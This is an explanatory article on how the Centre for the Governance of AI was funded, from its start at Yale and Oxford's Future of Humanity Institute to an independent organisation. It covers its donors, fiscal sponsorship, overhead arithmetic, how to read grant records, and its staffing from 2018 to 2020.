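# How the Centre for the Governance of AI Was Funded, from Oxford Programme to Independent Organisation

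## GovAI, its hosts and its donors

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit think tank with offices in London and Washington, DC. It studies AI governance, which covers the laws, company policies, institutions and international agreements through which people can steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Researchers in the field ask, for instance, whether a government should regulate AI models according to the computing power used to train them, or what evidence of safety a company should have before releasing one.

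GovAI publishes research, trains newcomers to the field, and advises governments and AI companies. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a range of research projects. One researcher compared the cost of a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates, and found the totals similar. Another estimated that, under certain assumptions, help from AI could raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. The main training programme, a three-month fellowship, drew 9,700 applications in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025 for a few dozen places. (GovAI's director counts 74 fellows for 2025, but the figure in the chapter on training is 81.) GovAI's Markus Anderljung helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a vice-chair, and other staff have worked on loan in the British government's technology department.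 Donations pay for GovAI's work, which cost $11.9 million in 2025.

### From a Yale research group to two legal entities

The political scientist Allan Dafoe started the group at Yale University in 2016. In 2017 it gained a base at Oxford called the Governance of AI Program, which was part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute in the Faculty of Philosophy. The programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018, still within FHI. In 2021 GovAI left the university to adopt a more flexible legal form, and Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group, replaced Dafoe as its head. FHI closed in 2024.

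GovAI dates its start to the Yale group of 2016, but the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good with money and careers), dates it to 2018. A grant total that starts in 2018 leaves out the money that came before the centre had its name.

When GovAI left Oxford University in 2021, it had no legal entity of its own. It relaunched that year under what it called temporary fiscal sponsorship by the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity, which received and administered GovAI's money on its behalf. It fully separated only in 2024, when it spun out of its sponsor, by then Effective Ventures. GovAI's website now describes the 2021 move as a step to become an independent 501(c)(3) nonprofit, the American legal form for a tax-exempt charity. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), a US nonprofit now wholly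 controls a British company limited by guarantee, a form of company without shareholders. Each has its own staff and board.

### The donors

GovAI has never had many large donors. It acknowledged in its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) that it had relied on a few funders who gave multi-year support, the largest of which was Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy finds and assesses grants, but most of the money belongs to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so the couple rely on Open Philanthropy's. This is why the grant pages use the word "recommended" instead of "made".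 In November 2025 the organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving to signal that it now advises other donors too (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also separates the people who assess applicants from those who provide the money. Its *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) describes a round in which six recommenders advised three funders: Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur; and the fund itself. Each recommender estimated in a spreadsheet how much good additional money would do at each applicant. The funders and recommenders then used these estimates to simulate many ways of delegating the decisions. The fund designed the process to favour applicants that at least one recommender was excited about, so a grant from it need not mean that the whole panel agreed.

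Effective Altruism Funds (EA Funds) collects donations from the public, and appointed managers choose the recipients. Its Long-Term Future Fund has supported GovAI. The fund's managers reported in EA Funds' *July 2021* (2021) that it had received $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Part of the money from two of GovAI's listed supporters can therefore come from the same person.

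When GovAI relaunched in 2021, it thanked the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019 that has since changed its name twice. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had assets of about $200 million, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. It now operates as Macroscopic Ventures. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million and lists the AI company Anthropic among its past investments.

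Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors on where to give, appears among GovAI's supporters from 2024. It too has a tie to the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, which gave Longview early money for its running costs. That does not make Longview's grants Open Philanthropy's grants, but the two may not have judged GovAI entirely independently.

According to the EA Forum, by July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and more than $170,000 from EA Funds. On these figures, Open Philanthropy gave about four-fifths of the money from the three donors.

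### What strings a grant can carry

Donors can give general support, which the recipient can spend on any of its work, or a project grant, which pays for one named thing, such as a workshop or a post. In practice, the distinction is not always clear. Open Philanthropy labelled a $450,000 grant to GovAI in 2020 as general support, but also recorded that GovAI intended to use it for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc. Such an intention is normally less binding than a restriction, so if a visitor had cancelled, GovAI could presumably have spent the money on something else.

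A conditional commitment is a promise to pay only if something happens. A donor might, for example, offer a university the salary for a new professor, payable once it has hired one. If nobody takes the post, the donor pays nothing, although a public database may already list the full sum.

### Three routes for the same $100,000

A donor's money reaches the research through whichever body can legally receive it. Suppose a donor gives $100,000 for GovAI's work. The overhead rates below are illustrative, not the actual rates of Oxford or any sponsor.

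While GovAI was part of Oxford, a direct gift to the centre went to the university, because a centre inside an institute inside a faculty cannot own a bank account or employ anyone. In such an arrangement, the university employs the researchers on its own pay scales, signs the contracts and holds the gift in an account earmarked for the centre. It also charges overhead for administration. If overhead is 15% of direct costs, a $100,000 gift covers $86,957 of direct costs (100,000 ÷ 1.15) and $13,043 of overhead. In return, the centre gets payroll, buildings and a personnel office. It must also follow the university's rules on hiring and purchasing, whether or not they suit it.

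A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that hosts a project with no legal entity of its own. The sponsor receives the grant, employs the staff, signs the contracts and answers to the regulator. The project's director decides how to spend the money, within the sponsor's policies. Sponsors commonly charge a percentage of the gift, while a university adds a percentage to costs. This makes sponsors' rates look lower by comparison than they are, since a 15% mark-up on costs equals 13% of the gift. From a $100,000 gift, a sponsor charging 7% keeps $7,000 and leaves the project $93,000. But the project may still have to pay for its own office and an operations manager. If those cost $8,000, it has $85,000 for research, slightly less than the roughly $87,000 it would have at a university charging 15%.

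(A charity can also play this part alongside a university. The 2020 grant went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity that supports university research groups, at a time when GovAI was still at Oxford.)

Since 2024, a donor has been able to give to GovAI's own entity. GovAI employs its staff, signs its own leases and pays no host fee, but it also has to do everything its host used to do. Its operations team more than doubled in size in 2024, partly to take over work from Effective Ventures, and it has since hired a general counsel and gone through its first audit. If administration takes 18% of spending, $82,000 of the donor's $100,000 is left for research. In this hypothetical case, giving directly leaves less for research than the other routes, even though there is no host fee. In return, GovAI gains control over how its administration works.

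Real overhead figures need the same suspicion, because organisations define overhead differently. GovAI reported $1.1 million of "overheads" for 2023, 28% of the $3.9 million it spent. In its next report, GovAI dropped that category and divided its costs into staff, operations, contract services and facilities, so readers can't tell from the two breakdowns whether overhead went up or down.

### How to read a grant record

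In November 2025 Open Philanthropy publicly listed ten grants to GovAI, totalling $12,994,152. This total differs from the amount Open Philanthropy had given GovAI, for reasons that apply to most grant databases.

The list identifies grants by the recipient's name, and its oldest entry dates from 2020. It omits earlier grants to Yale and FHI, even those that paid for the people who became GovAI. The EA Forum's figure of "nearly $3 million" has the same gap, since it matches the sum of only two entries on the list, $450,000 in 2020 and a later $2,537,600 for field-building. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's records are clearer because they have separate columns for the funder, the organisation and the receiving charity. Its *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $17,000 from McCaleb for GovAI, paid to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, so a search only for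 payments to GovAI would miss it.

Recent grants can also be missing from Open Philanthropy's list. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records a $2.8 million grant that was not on the list five months later. The same record mentions support in May 2025, but no title on the list carries that date. That grant could also be missing, or it could be listed under a different date. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, entries usually appear within a few months, and the funder sometimes groups similar grants into one entry and in rare cases keeps a grant private.

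Then there are the dates. Good Ventures' records carry the date of the award, which is when the funder made its decision. Neither database has a column for the date of payment, and a large grant may arrive in instalments over years. One entry on the list is a general support grant of $400,000 from November 2024. Only on the separate page, Open Philanthropy's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)*, does it turn out to cover two years. Spread evenly, that is $200,000 a year. (Another entry has exactly the same title and an amount of $600,000. It looks like a duplicate or a correction, but the two stand on the list as separate grants.)

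The amount listed for a grant can also change after the grant is made. Open Philanthropy's page for the 2023 general support grant, last revised in March 2024, listed $1.5 million. By July 2024, Good Ventures listed the same grant at $3 million. Because the grant kept its 2023 label, two people who looked it up four months apart could correctly report different amounts. A figure from a grant database therefore needs the date of the page beside it.

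GovAI drew on $4.2 million of donations in 2023, some new and some promised earlier, and spent $3.9 million. Open Philanthropy's $3 million grant equals 77% of that spending, but this isn't its share of GovAI's budget for the year, because the grant was half that size until after the year had ended and some of the spending came from older commitments.

Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* explains that communications staff drafted the text of a grant page, the employee who had investigated the grant approved it, and the recipient sometimes got to suggest corrections. GovAI's staff reviewed the page for the 2020 grant before it was published. A grant page is good evidence of the amount and the stated purpose, but much weaker evidence of what the funder and recipient said to each other beforehand. From mid-2025 the funder stopped writing these summaries for most grants,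 so the newest grants have the least explanation.

GovAI's funding history divides into six episodes, according to where the money went and who held it.

| Period | Episode | Main route |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2018 | First grants | University |
| 2018 | Award to the Future of Humanity Institute | University |
| 2020 and 2021 | Money sent around the university | Outside charity, with GovAI still at Oxford |
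| 2021 | Departure from Oxford | Temporary fiscal sponsor |
| 2022 to 2024 | Growth under a sponsor | Fiscal sponsor |
| 2024 to 2026 | Separate organisation | GovAI's own entity |

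## The first grants, 2015 to mid-2018

Five grants helped turn a loose group at Yale and Oxford into a research programme. They came from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology.

| Award | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Joint centre at Oxford and Cambridge | $1,500,000 | AI policy research |
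| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £1,620,452 | General support |
| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Yale | $299,320 | Dafoe's research |
| Mid-2018, probably July | Open Philanthropy | Oxford | £323,646 | Dafoe's research |
| July 2018 | Future of Life Institute | Dafoe, listed at Yale | $276,000 | "Governance of AI Programme" |

The three awards for Dafoe's own research total $1,005,090. The other two went to larger organisations that spent some of the money on people who later formed GovAI, but the funders' accounts of those awards don't show how much.

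### The policy centre of 2015

In January 2015 Elon Musk promised FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and FLI invited proposals. Its largest award that year went to FHI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, for a joint centre to develop AI policies for governments and industry. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) puts the award at $1.5 million. *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (University of Oxford, 2015) gives £1m, roughly the same sum at the exchange rate of the time.

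Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the same round. Its staff had read the first applications with help from a technical adviser, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and concluded that the $6 million FLI had set aside would leave good proposals unfunded. Open Philanthropy also sent people to the meeting where the panel decided the awards. Oxford named both Musk and Open Philanthropy as sources of the centre's money. But Open Philanthropy intended its contribution for proposals that would otherwise have gone unfunded, so its share of the centre's award, the largest in the round, may be small.

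The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hired Miles Brundage in 2016 as the centre's policy research fellow. Kumar also lists the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which Dafoe was setting up with Carrick Flynn, a project manager at FHI, among the centre's projects. In its 2016 review, FHI counted eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers in the group. The group is presumably the Yale one from which GovAI dates its start, although Flynn worked for FHI.

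The Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018) describes the Governance of AI Program as the main research programme to have evolved from the 2015 centre. FLI had an interest in describing its own grant that way, but FHI's review from 2016 supports the claim because it shows Dafoe already working with FHI staff while the centre was running.

### Reserves for FHI

FHI announced in its review of 2016 that it was recruiting a leading specialist in international relations from a top American university, a description that fits Dafoe. Such a hire requires money that an institute can promise in advance. FHI had little of it because most of its income came from academic grants, which arrived irregularly and were hard to predict.

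In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended £1,620,452 ($1,995,425) to FHI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), FHI planned to use £1 million to raise its unrestricted reserves from about £327,000 to £1.327 million. The remaining £620,452 would support new junior staff. (The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported a grant of "roughly £1.7m". The figures agree if one adds the £88,922 in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017), an earlier grant for hiring the biosecurity specialist Piers Millett, which the funder regarded as part of the same gift.)

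Open Philanthropy estimated that FHI spent about £1 million a year. At that rate, the old reserves would have lasted about four months and the new ones about sixteen. FHI expected to spend £1.3 million in 2017, which would shorten these periods to three and twelve months.

Reserves matter for hiring because grant decisions and job offers run on different timetables. Suppose an institute of FHI's size wants to employ a researcher for two years, at a total cost of £120,000. It has applied for a grant that would cover the post, but the answer is six months away and the chance of success is one in three. (The salary and the odds are invented.)

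Without reserves, the institute can only offer the job on condition that the grant arrives, and a candidate with a firm offer from another university will probably take that instead. With reserves, the institute can make a firm offer today. If the grant arrives, it covers the salary and the reserves stay almost intact. If it doesn't, the institute pays the £120,000 itself. On average the firm offer costs the institute two-thirds of that, £80,000, but it must be able to cover the whole sum.

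The number of promises of this kind it can make at once depends on its reserves. If the director wants to keep £250,000, or three months' spending, untouched for emergencies, reserves of £327,000 leave £77,000, which is too little to guarantee even one post, while reserves of £1.327 million leave £1,077,000, enough to guarantee eight.

Reserves can also bridge a gap between grants. If a grant that funds a researcher at £60,000 a year ends in March and the next begins in September, £30,000 keeps that person employed. Open Philanthropy gave both firm offers and bridging as reasons for its grant, and thought FHI could do much less of either with £327,000.

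The rest of the published case was mostly about FHI's existing strengths. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, considered FHI's director, Nick Bostrom, a particularly original thinker. Beckstead called Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of the risks from advanced AI to date, and thought a key benefit of the grant was that it might increase Bostrom's output. Beckstead also valued FHI's technical work with Google DeepMind. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions about AI.

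Neither Dafoe nor a governance programme appears in this case. Open Philanthropy's later *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* says that the funder's general support helped fund part of the Governance of AI Program, but gives no amount. GovAI's early income therefore included some, but not all, of the £1.6 million.

### Dafoe's move from Yale to Oxford

Dafoe had long been interested in AI but had planned to work on it only after getting tenure. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, changed that plan in 2016. He had privately used Go to judge how much time was left. Once a machine could win at it, he decided not to wait and wrote to Bostrom.

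Dafoe was still an assistant professor at Yale, and a sabbatical made it possible to do the work without resigning. Open Philanthropy supported this arrangement with two gifts to Yale totalling $299,320. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* dates the award to July 2017. The money was for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, along with Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance for the work in Oxford. Open Philanthropy expected Dafoe to do part of the research at FHI over the following year.

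By the autumn Dafoe was on leave from Yale and organising FHI's AI strategy team with Flynn. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) also described him as writing a research agenda and developing the relationship with Oxford University. Around the turn of the year the Future of Humanity Institute (2018) announced the Governance of AI Program, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. The programme would follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but focus on more advanced future systems.

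Open Philanthropy then gave Oxford £323,646 ($429,770) for the same research, which Dafoe would lead at FHI. The date matters, because a gift in 2017 could have paid for the programme's launch and a gift in mid-2018 could not. Several pieces of evidence point to mid-2018, most likely July:

- Open Philanthropy referred back to its support "in 2017, while Professor Dafoe was at Yale".
- The Yale gifts covered roughly a year from July 2017, so the project would have needed new money the next summer.
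- Oxford employed Dafoe from 4 September 2018, according to the University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study for Britain's national assessment of university research.
- The two amounts imply an exchange rate of $1.328 to the pound. Sterling traded well above that from January to April 2018 and was back near it by June.
- In the list of grants to Oxford from Open Philanthropy, which appears to run from newest to oldest, the gift stands below an award of October 2018.

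None of these would settle the matter alone, but together they leave little room for another date.

When Dafoe changed employers, the recipient of the gifts changed from Yale to Oxford, but their purpose stayed the same. FHI's reserves, however, belonged to the institute regardless of who joined or left. A new programme could use both, since the gifts paid for its leader and assistants, and the reserves made it less risky for FHI to hire other staff to work with them.

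### The Future of Life Institute's grant

In 2018, FLI awarded $276,000 for a "Governance of AI Programme", again with money from Musk's 2015 pledge. Conn (2018) announced this award and nine others on 25 July in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*. The online record of the award, Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023), is dated 1 February 2023, when FLI posted it.

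The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) says that 181 teams requested a total of $47 million, of which FLI could give $2 million. Dafoe's award tied with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's as the largest of the ten. Dafoe's subject was unusual, as FLI expected to spend about 70% of the money on computer science and related technical fields.

The application promised work in four areas:

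- the state of Chinese AI research and policy thought;
- the changing relationships between governments and AI research firms;
- the prospects for verifying agreements on how AI is used and developed;
- the properties of AI systems that matter strategically and may guide how states approach AI governance.

In at least two of these areas, FLI was backing researchers who had already begun work on their questions. GovAI published Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* in March 2018, four months before the award. Brundage had begun a paper on verifiable and enforceable agreements in the spring of 2017, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017).

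The grant came with more conditions than Open Philanthropy published for its gifts. Under the rules in Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), projects could run for up to three years from September 2018. Researchers had to report yearly on their progress and spending, and a committee could then renew a grant, cut it, end it or offer more. Overhead could not exceed 15%. Dafoe's $276,000 is $240,000 plus 15%, so the applicants may have budgeted $240,000 for the research and added the maximum overhead.

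The money went through a donor-advised fund, a charity account from which the donor recommends grants, to the lead researcher's institution. FLI's announcement placed Dafoe at Yale, but Oxford began employing him on 4 September, three days after the earliest possible payment date, so it is unclear which university received the money. GovAI counted the grant as its own in its annual report for 2018.

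### How far the programme answered the funder's worries

Open Philanthropy published its doubts about FHI alongside its case for the March 2017 grant. The governance programme changed some of the things that worried the funder, but it was not a response to those doubts, because FHI had already announced its search for an international relations specialist.

One of Open Philanthropy's worries was that FHI's junior researchers got little attention from senior ones. It thought that more guidance might help them choose better projects or carry them out better. Dafoe, a professor, joined the AI strategy team with the job of organising it. By the autumn of 2017 the team included Jade Leung, a new doctoral student in international relations, and an intern working on models of AI races.

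But supervisors have limited time, and Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that the team had more ideas than it could develop because community building and speaking at events left too little time for research. GovAI later gave Leung and Markus Anderljung project management work equal to one and a half full-time posts. That probably reduced Dafoe's administrative work, but it could not replace a senior researcher's advice.

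Open Philanthropy also suspected that much of FHI's most important work depended on Bostrom. His own research already had funding, and he gave junior staff relatively little guidance, so the funder feared that the impact of further money might "scale strongly sublinearly", meaning that doubling the budget might bring much less than double the results. This concern is in tension with the hope that the grant would boost Bostrom's output, since more money for FHI would not give him more time.

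The programme clearly made the group less dependent on Bostrom, partly by making it more dependent on Dafoe. GovAI's report for 2018 summarises ten works, and Bostrom wrote or co-wrote two of them. Junior researchers were lead authors of the two reports with the widest press coverage, Brundage on the malicious use of AI and Ding on China. Dafoe was an author of five of the ten works, although one of these, the malicious use report, had 26 authors.

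FHI made slower progress on the funder's concern about its limited experience with policy analysis and advocacy, though the team did gain practice in giving evidence. In 2017 Brundage spoke to a parliamentary group on AI and helped Dafoe write FHI's submission to a House of Lords committee. The University of Oxford credits Bostrom's testimony and FHI's written evidence with informing that committee's recommendations, including one that AI researchers who apply for grants should show awareness of possible misuse. Oxford made this claim in a case study written to demonstrate influence, so it probably presents the connection as strongly as it can.

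The team was not ready to advise governments on what to do next, which is harder than giving evidence. In a 2018 article that FLI added to Kumar's profile of the centre, Leung said the group had no sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term because too much about the problem was still uncertain. Brundage, who had done much of the early policy work, left Oxford in August 2018.

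The remaining concern was that FHI had limited technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology. The programme could do little about this, but Open Philanthropy expected FHI's recent and forthcoming hires to help.

Open Philanthropy also listed questions to ask FHI later. It wanted to know whom FHI had hired and what they had produced, which research had mattered most, whether the reserves had been useful, and whether FHI had won other grants. It also planned to ask about Millett's work and the collaborations with AI companies. The governance programme supplied some of the answers. By the end of 2018 it had five full-time researchers and FLI's grant. (In the interview published that May, Dafoe had spoken of almost a dozen people, a number that probably included students and affiliates.)

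The question about the reserves is harder to answer from outside. Open Philanthropy said that its general support had helped fund part of the programme, but did not separate the £1 million for reserves from the £620,452 for junior staff. A reserve can also be useful without being spent, if it lets an institute make a firm job offer and a grant then pays the salary. Whatever FHI told the funder in private, Open Philanthropy was satisfied enough to recommend a much larger package in July 2018, partly so that FHI could keep and attract researchers for the governance programme.

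## The 2018 award to the Future of Humanity Institute

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy offered FHI up to £13,428,434 over three years, more than eight times its grant of March 2017. The money was for work on advanced AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy (the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-term future). According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, the largest parts were a training programme for researchers, led by FHI's Owen Cotton-Barratt, and funding to keep and attract staff in biosecurity and in the Governance of AI Program.

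FHI set up its training programme, the Research Scholars Programme, to address a recruitment problem. Sandberg (2024), a long-serving FHI researcher, recalls in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute's job advertisements attracted great interest, but applicants often seemed too focused on narrow topics. The programme gave promising young researchers two years at the institute to learn its way of working.

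The news came out on 10 October, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) announced that it would get £6 million up front and the rest only as it hired people. It called the donation the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. That claim was based on the maximum amount, and FHI did not say whether £6 million alone would have been a record.

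Spread evenly, the maximum came to about £4.5 million a year. The guaranteed £6 million alone came to £2 million a year, twice FHI's whole budget of about £1 million a year in early 2017.

FHI would have struggled to spend the maximum. Sandberg says its staff peaked at around 40, just before the pandemic. Spending £4.5 million a year would have meant about £112,000 per person from this award alone, and FHI had other funders too. It was also running out of room, and by late 2019 it was putting desks wherever they would fit.

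### Why the published totals differ

FHI and the university announced £13.3 million, while Open Philanthropy's page gives £13.4 million because Open Philanthropy later revised the figure. Good Ventures has an earlier version of the same entry, last updated in September 2019, which gives a maximum of £13,328,434. Open Philanthropy revised its own page in November 2018, June and September 2019, December 2020, and January 2021. After the last two revisions, the maximum was exactly £100,000 higher, with no published reason.

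The mix of currencies is more misleading, because it makes the money Open Philanthropy had committed look like nearly the whole award. Open Philanthropy states the maximum in pounds (£13,428,434) but the commitment in dollars ($12,250,810). At $1.30 to the pound, the maximum is worth about $17.5 million, so the commitment is only 70% of it.

| Date of the figures | Maximum | Committed | Committed, in pounds at $1.30 | Share of maximum |
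|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | £13.3 million | £6 million | £6.0 million | 45% |
| September 2019 | £13,328,434 | $12,066,810 | £9.3 million | 70% |
| January 2021 | £13,428,434 | $12,250,810 | £9.4 million | 70% |

The conversion is approximate because Open Philanthropy converted each commitment at that day's exchange rate and did not publish the rates. At $1.22 to the pound, the last share would be 75%.

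In the award's first fourteen months, Open Philanthropy committed roughly £3.3 million beyond the up-front sum. In the next sixteen months the total rose by only $184,000, and the extra £100,000 could account for most of that. If the page was up to date, FHI unlocked almost none of the remaining conditional money between September 2019 and January 2021. By January 2021, only about six months of the three years remained.

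Later accounts often omit "up to" when giving the size of the award. GovAI wrote in its 2018 report that FHI had been awarded £13.3 million, and Sandberg lists a grant of the same size, although he adds that a large part of it remained unspent. He also describes Open Philanthropy's funding as unrestricted. That description fits the general support of 2017 better than the 2018 package, which had named purposes and a condition on more than half the money.

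### GovAI's share

Published sources don't show how much of the award was for GovAI. The recipient was FHI, and Open Philanthropy's list of grants has a single entry for the whole package. The grant page names the largest components but doesn't give their amounts. GovAI's own report mentions the £13.3 million, which was for all of FHI, alongside the $276,000 that the Future of Life Institute gave for GovAI's programme.

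The size of GovAI's team gives a rough idea of its share of the award. GovAI counted five core researchers at the end of 2018, seven in 2019 and nine in 2020, or 21 researcher-years. If it also had one and a half project managers throughout, the total is 25.5 staff-years. At an assumed £60,000 to £100,000 per person per year, the team would have cost between £1.5 million and £2.6 million, or 11% to 19% of the maximum award. This estimate leaves out fellowships, visitors and events. But it also assumes that the award paid for everyone, which it did not, so GovAI's share of the money FHI spent on staff could have been well below £2 million.

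Even the exact budget line for GovAI would not show everything it stood to gain from the award. In its 2018 report, GovAI looked forward to finding new researchers through the Research Scholars Programme and FHI's doctoral scholarships. The award paid for both, so a research scholar who worked on AI governance would have cost GovAI's budget nothing.

### What the hiring condition did

The public grant pages do not define "successful hiring", so the details of the condition are unknown. A simple version shows the effects that such a condition usually has. Suppose a donor offers to pay for ten new researchers at £75,000 a year each during a three-year award, starting on the day each one begins work. (The numbers are invented.)

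| What happens | Donor pays |
|---|---|
| All ten start at once | £2,250,000 |
| All ten start after a year | £1,500,000 |
| Five start after a year, and five posts stay empty | £750,000 |

Open Philanthropy had feared in 2017 that extra money for FHI would bring diminishing returns, so it had reason to avoid paying for empty posts. If FHI could not find enough good people, the money would stay with Good Ventures, which could give it to someone else. However, the condition required only that someone had taken the job, not that their work was good.

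Every month of delay costs the institute money. In the example, if an extra administrator at £45,000 a year could cut the average wait for ten researchers from twelve months to six, the institute would gain £375,000 in salaries, so it would make sense to spend on recruitment early. The institute is also tempted to appoint an adequate candidate now instead of waiting for a better one, although it has a reason to wait if it wants its grant renewed.

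Slow hiring also makes the jobs less attractive by shortening the contracts. If the money stops when the award ends, a researcher who starts on the first day can have a three-year contract, but one who starts eighteen months later can have only eighteen months. Good candidates with other offers may turn the job down, which delays the hire further. The institute can avoid this only if it has other money to promise, and FHI had the reserves it had built up with the 2017 grant.

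These incentives work only if the institute controls its own hiring. FHI was part of a faculty and hired through the university, so an extra administrator at FHI could prepare applications faster but could not speed up the approvals that followed. A host can also require proof that an entire contract is funded before it lets an institute make an offer, and a promise to pay after the hire may not be enough. With £6 million up front, FHI could guarantee many contracts before any of the conditional money arrived.

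At the end of 2018, GovAI reported that it was working with FHI's operations team to expand its hiring capacity, because many more people wanted to join than it could process. Sandberg blames the unspent money on the faculty's limited capacity for hiring and its later freezes. He warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, and the faculty may have had its reasons. But the funder's figures fit his account, since the commitments stopped growing at about the time he describes.

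The Oxford Martin School described the later money as "earmarked" for recruitment, while the University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* called it "contingent on hiring". The second wording is more accurate, because FHI could not count on the money until it had made the hire, whereas it could have planned around money already set aside.

The conditional money was probably also restricted to particular kinds of post. Open Philanthropy later gave FHI another £1,298,023 to hire more research scholars, when about £4 million of the 2018 award was probably still uncommitted. This separate grant would hardly have been necessary if FHI could have spent that £4 million on any hire.

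### GovAI's team from 2018 to 2020

GovAI grew steadily in these years, but by far less than the size of the award might suggest.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core researchers | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Affiliates and collaborators | Not counted | 16 | 21 |
| Fellows | None | 5 | 7 |
| Academic publications | Not counted separately | 9 | 15 |

The increase in publications is smaller than it looks because the reports for both years include the same five papers, which were accepted in 2019 for a conference in February 2020. If they count only towards 2019, the totals are nine for 2019 and ten for 2020.

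GovAI changed its name from a programme to a centre in 2018, partly to signal how much it had grown and planned to grow. Its two new project managers, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, did more than administrative work. Leung continued to publish research, and Anderljung gave his title as Head of Operations and Policy Engagement.

GovAI named nine arrivals for 2019. Toby Shevlane joined as a researcher, Ben Garfinkel and Remco Zwetsloot as doctoral scholars, and Hiski Haukkala as a policy expert. Ulrike Franke and Brian Tse became policy affiliates, and Carina Prunkl, Max Daniel and Andrew Trask became research affiliates. At least two were not new to the group. Garfinkel had been a founding member at Yale, and Zwetsloot had written GovAI's syllabus on AI and international security in 2018. This helps explain why the core team grew by only two despite the nine arrivals.

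GovAI also started its fellowship in 2019, and more than 250 people applied for what became five places. Fellows came for a short period, so GovAI could try out newcomers without finding years of salary for each.

The team's work covered a range of disciplines, although the reports usually give people's roles without their academic training. GovAI listed international security, the history of technology, law and public opinion among its fields. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about AI. Cullen O'Keefe used legal theory to design agreements that could survive a turbulent transition to advanced AI. Leung's doctoral thesis compared how control over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography had shifted as each technology matured. Garfinkel and Dafoe built simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, and found that growing investment on both sides favours the attacker at first and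 the defender later. The centre had few people in any one field, so the loss of a single researcher could end a line of work.

GovAI named three new researchers for 2020, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and Eoghan Stafford, all of them visitors. Barnhart and Trager came as senior fellows. Alexis Carlier became a project manager after Leung left. GovAI named no other new staff for that year, so the increase from seven core researchers to nine may consist largely of visitors, depending on whom it counted as core.

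These people can rarely be connected to the 2018 award. Over the three years GovAI thanked several other funders, including the Leverhulme Trust, the Future of Life Institute and the European Research Council. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund gave a further $250,000 for joint work with Zhang. In 2019 GovAI singled out Open Philanthropy for thanks, but did not say whose salary came from which grant.

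Garfinkel and Zwetsloot became doctoral scholars soon after the award created up to eight scholarships at FHI, so they may have held two of them. The award may also have paid the project managers, who arrived at about the right time, but FHI could have used earlier grants. The award probably did not fund the three visitors of 2020, because they match the two senior researchers and the postdoc whom GovAI planned to support with a separate Open Philanthropy grant that year.

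### Short posts and departures

Many of the people who helped start the programme in 2017 had left by the end of 2020, including at least four of the nine in a launch photograph in Sandberg's history. Carrick Flynn and Roxanne Heston worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, DC, and Zhang was at Cornell University. Leung had also left, after three years as a doctoral student, a project manager and one of the centre's most visible speakers.

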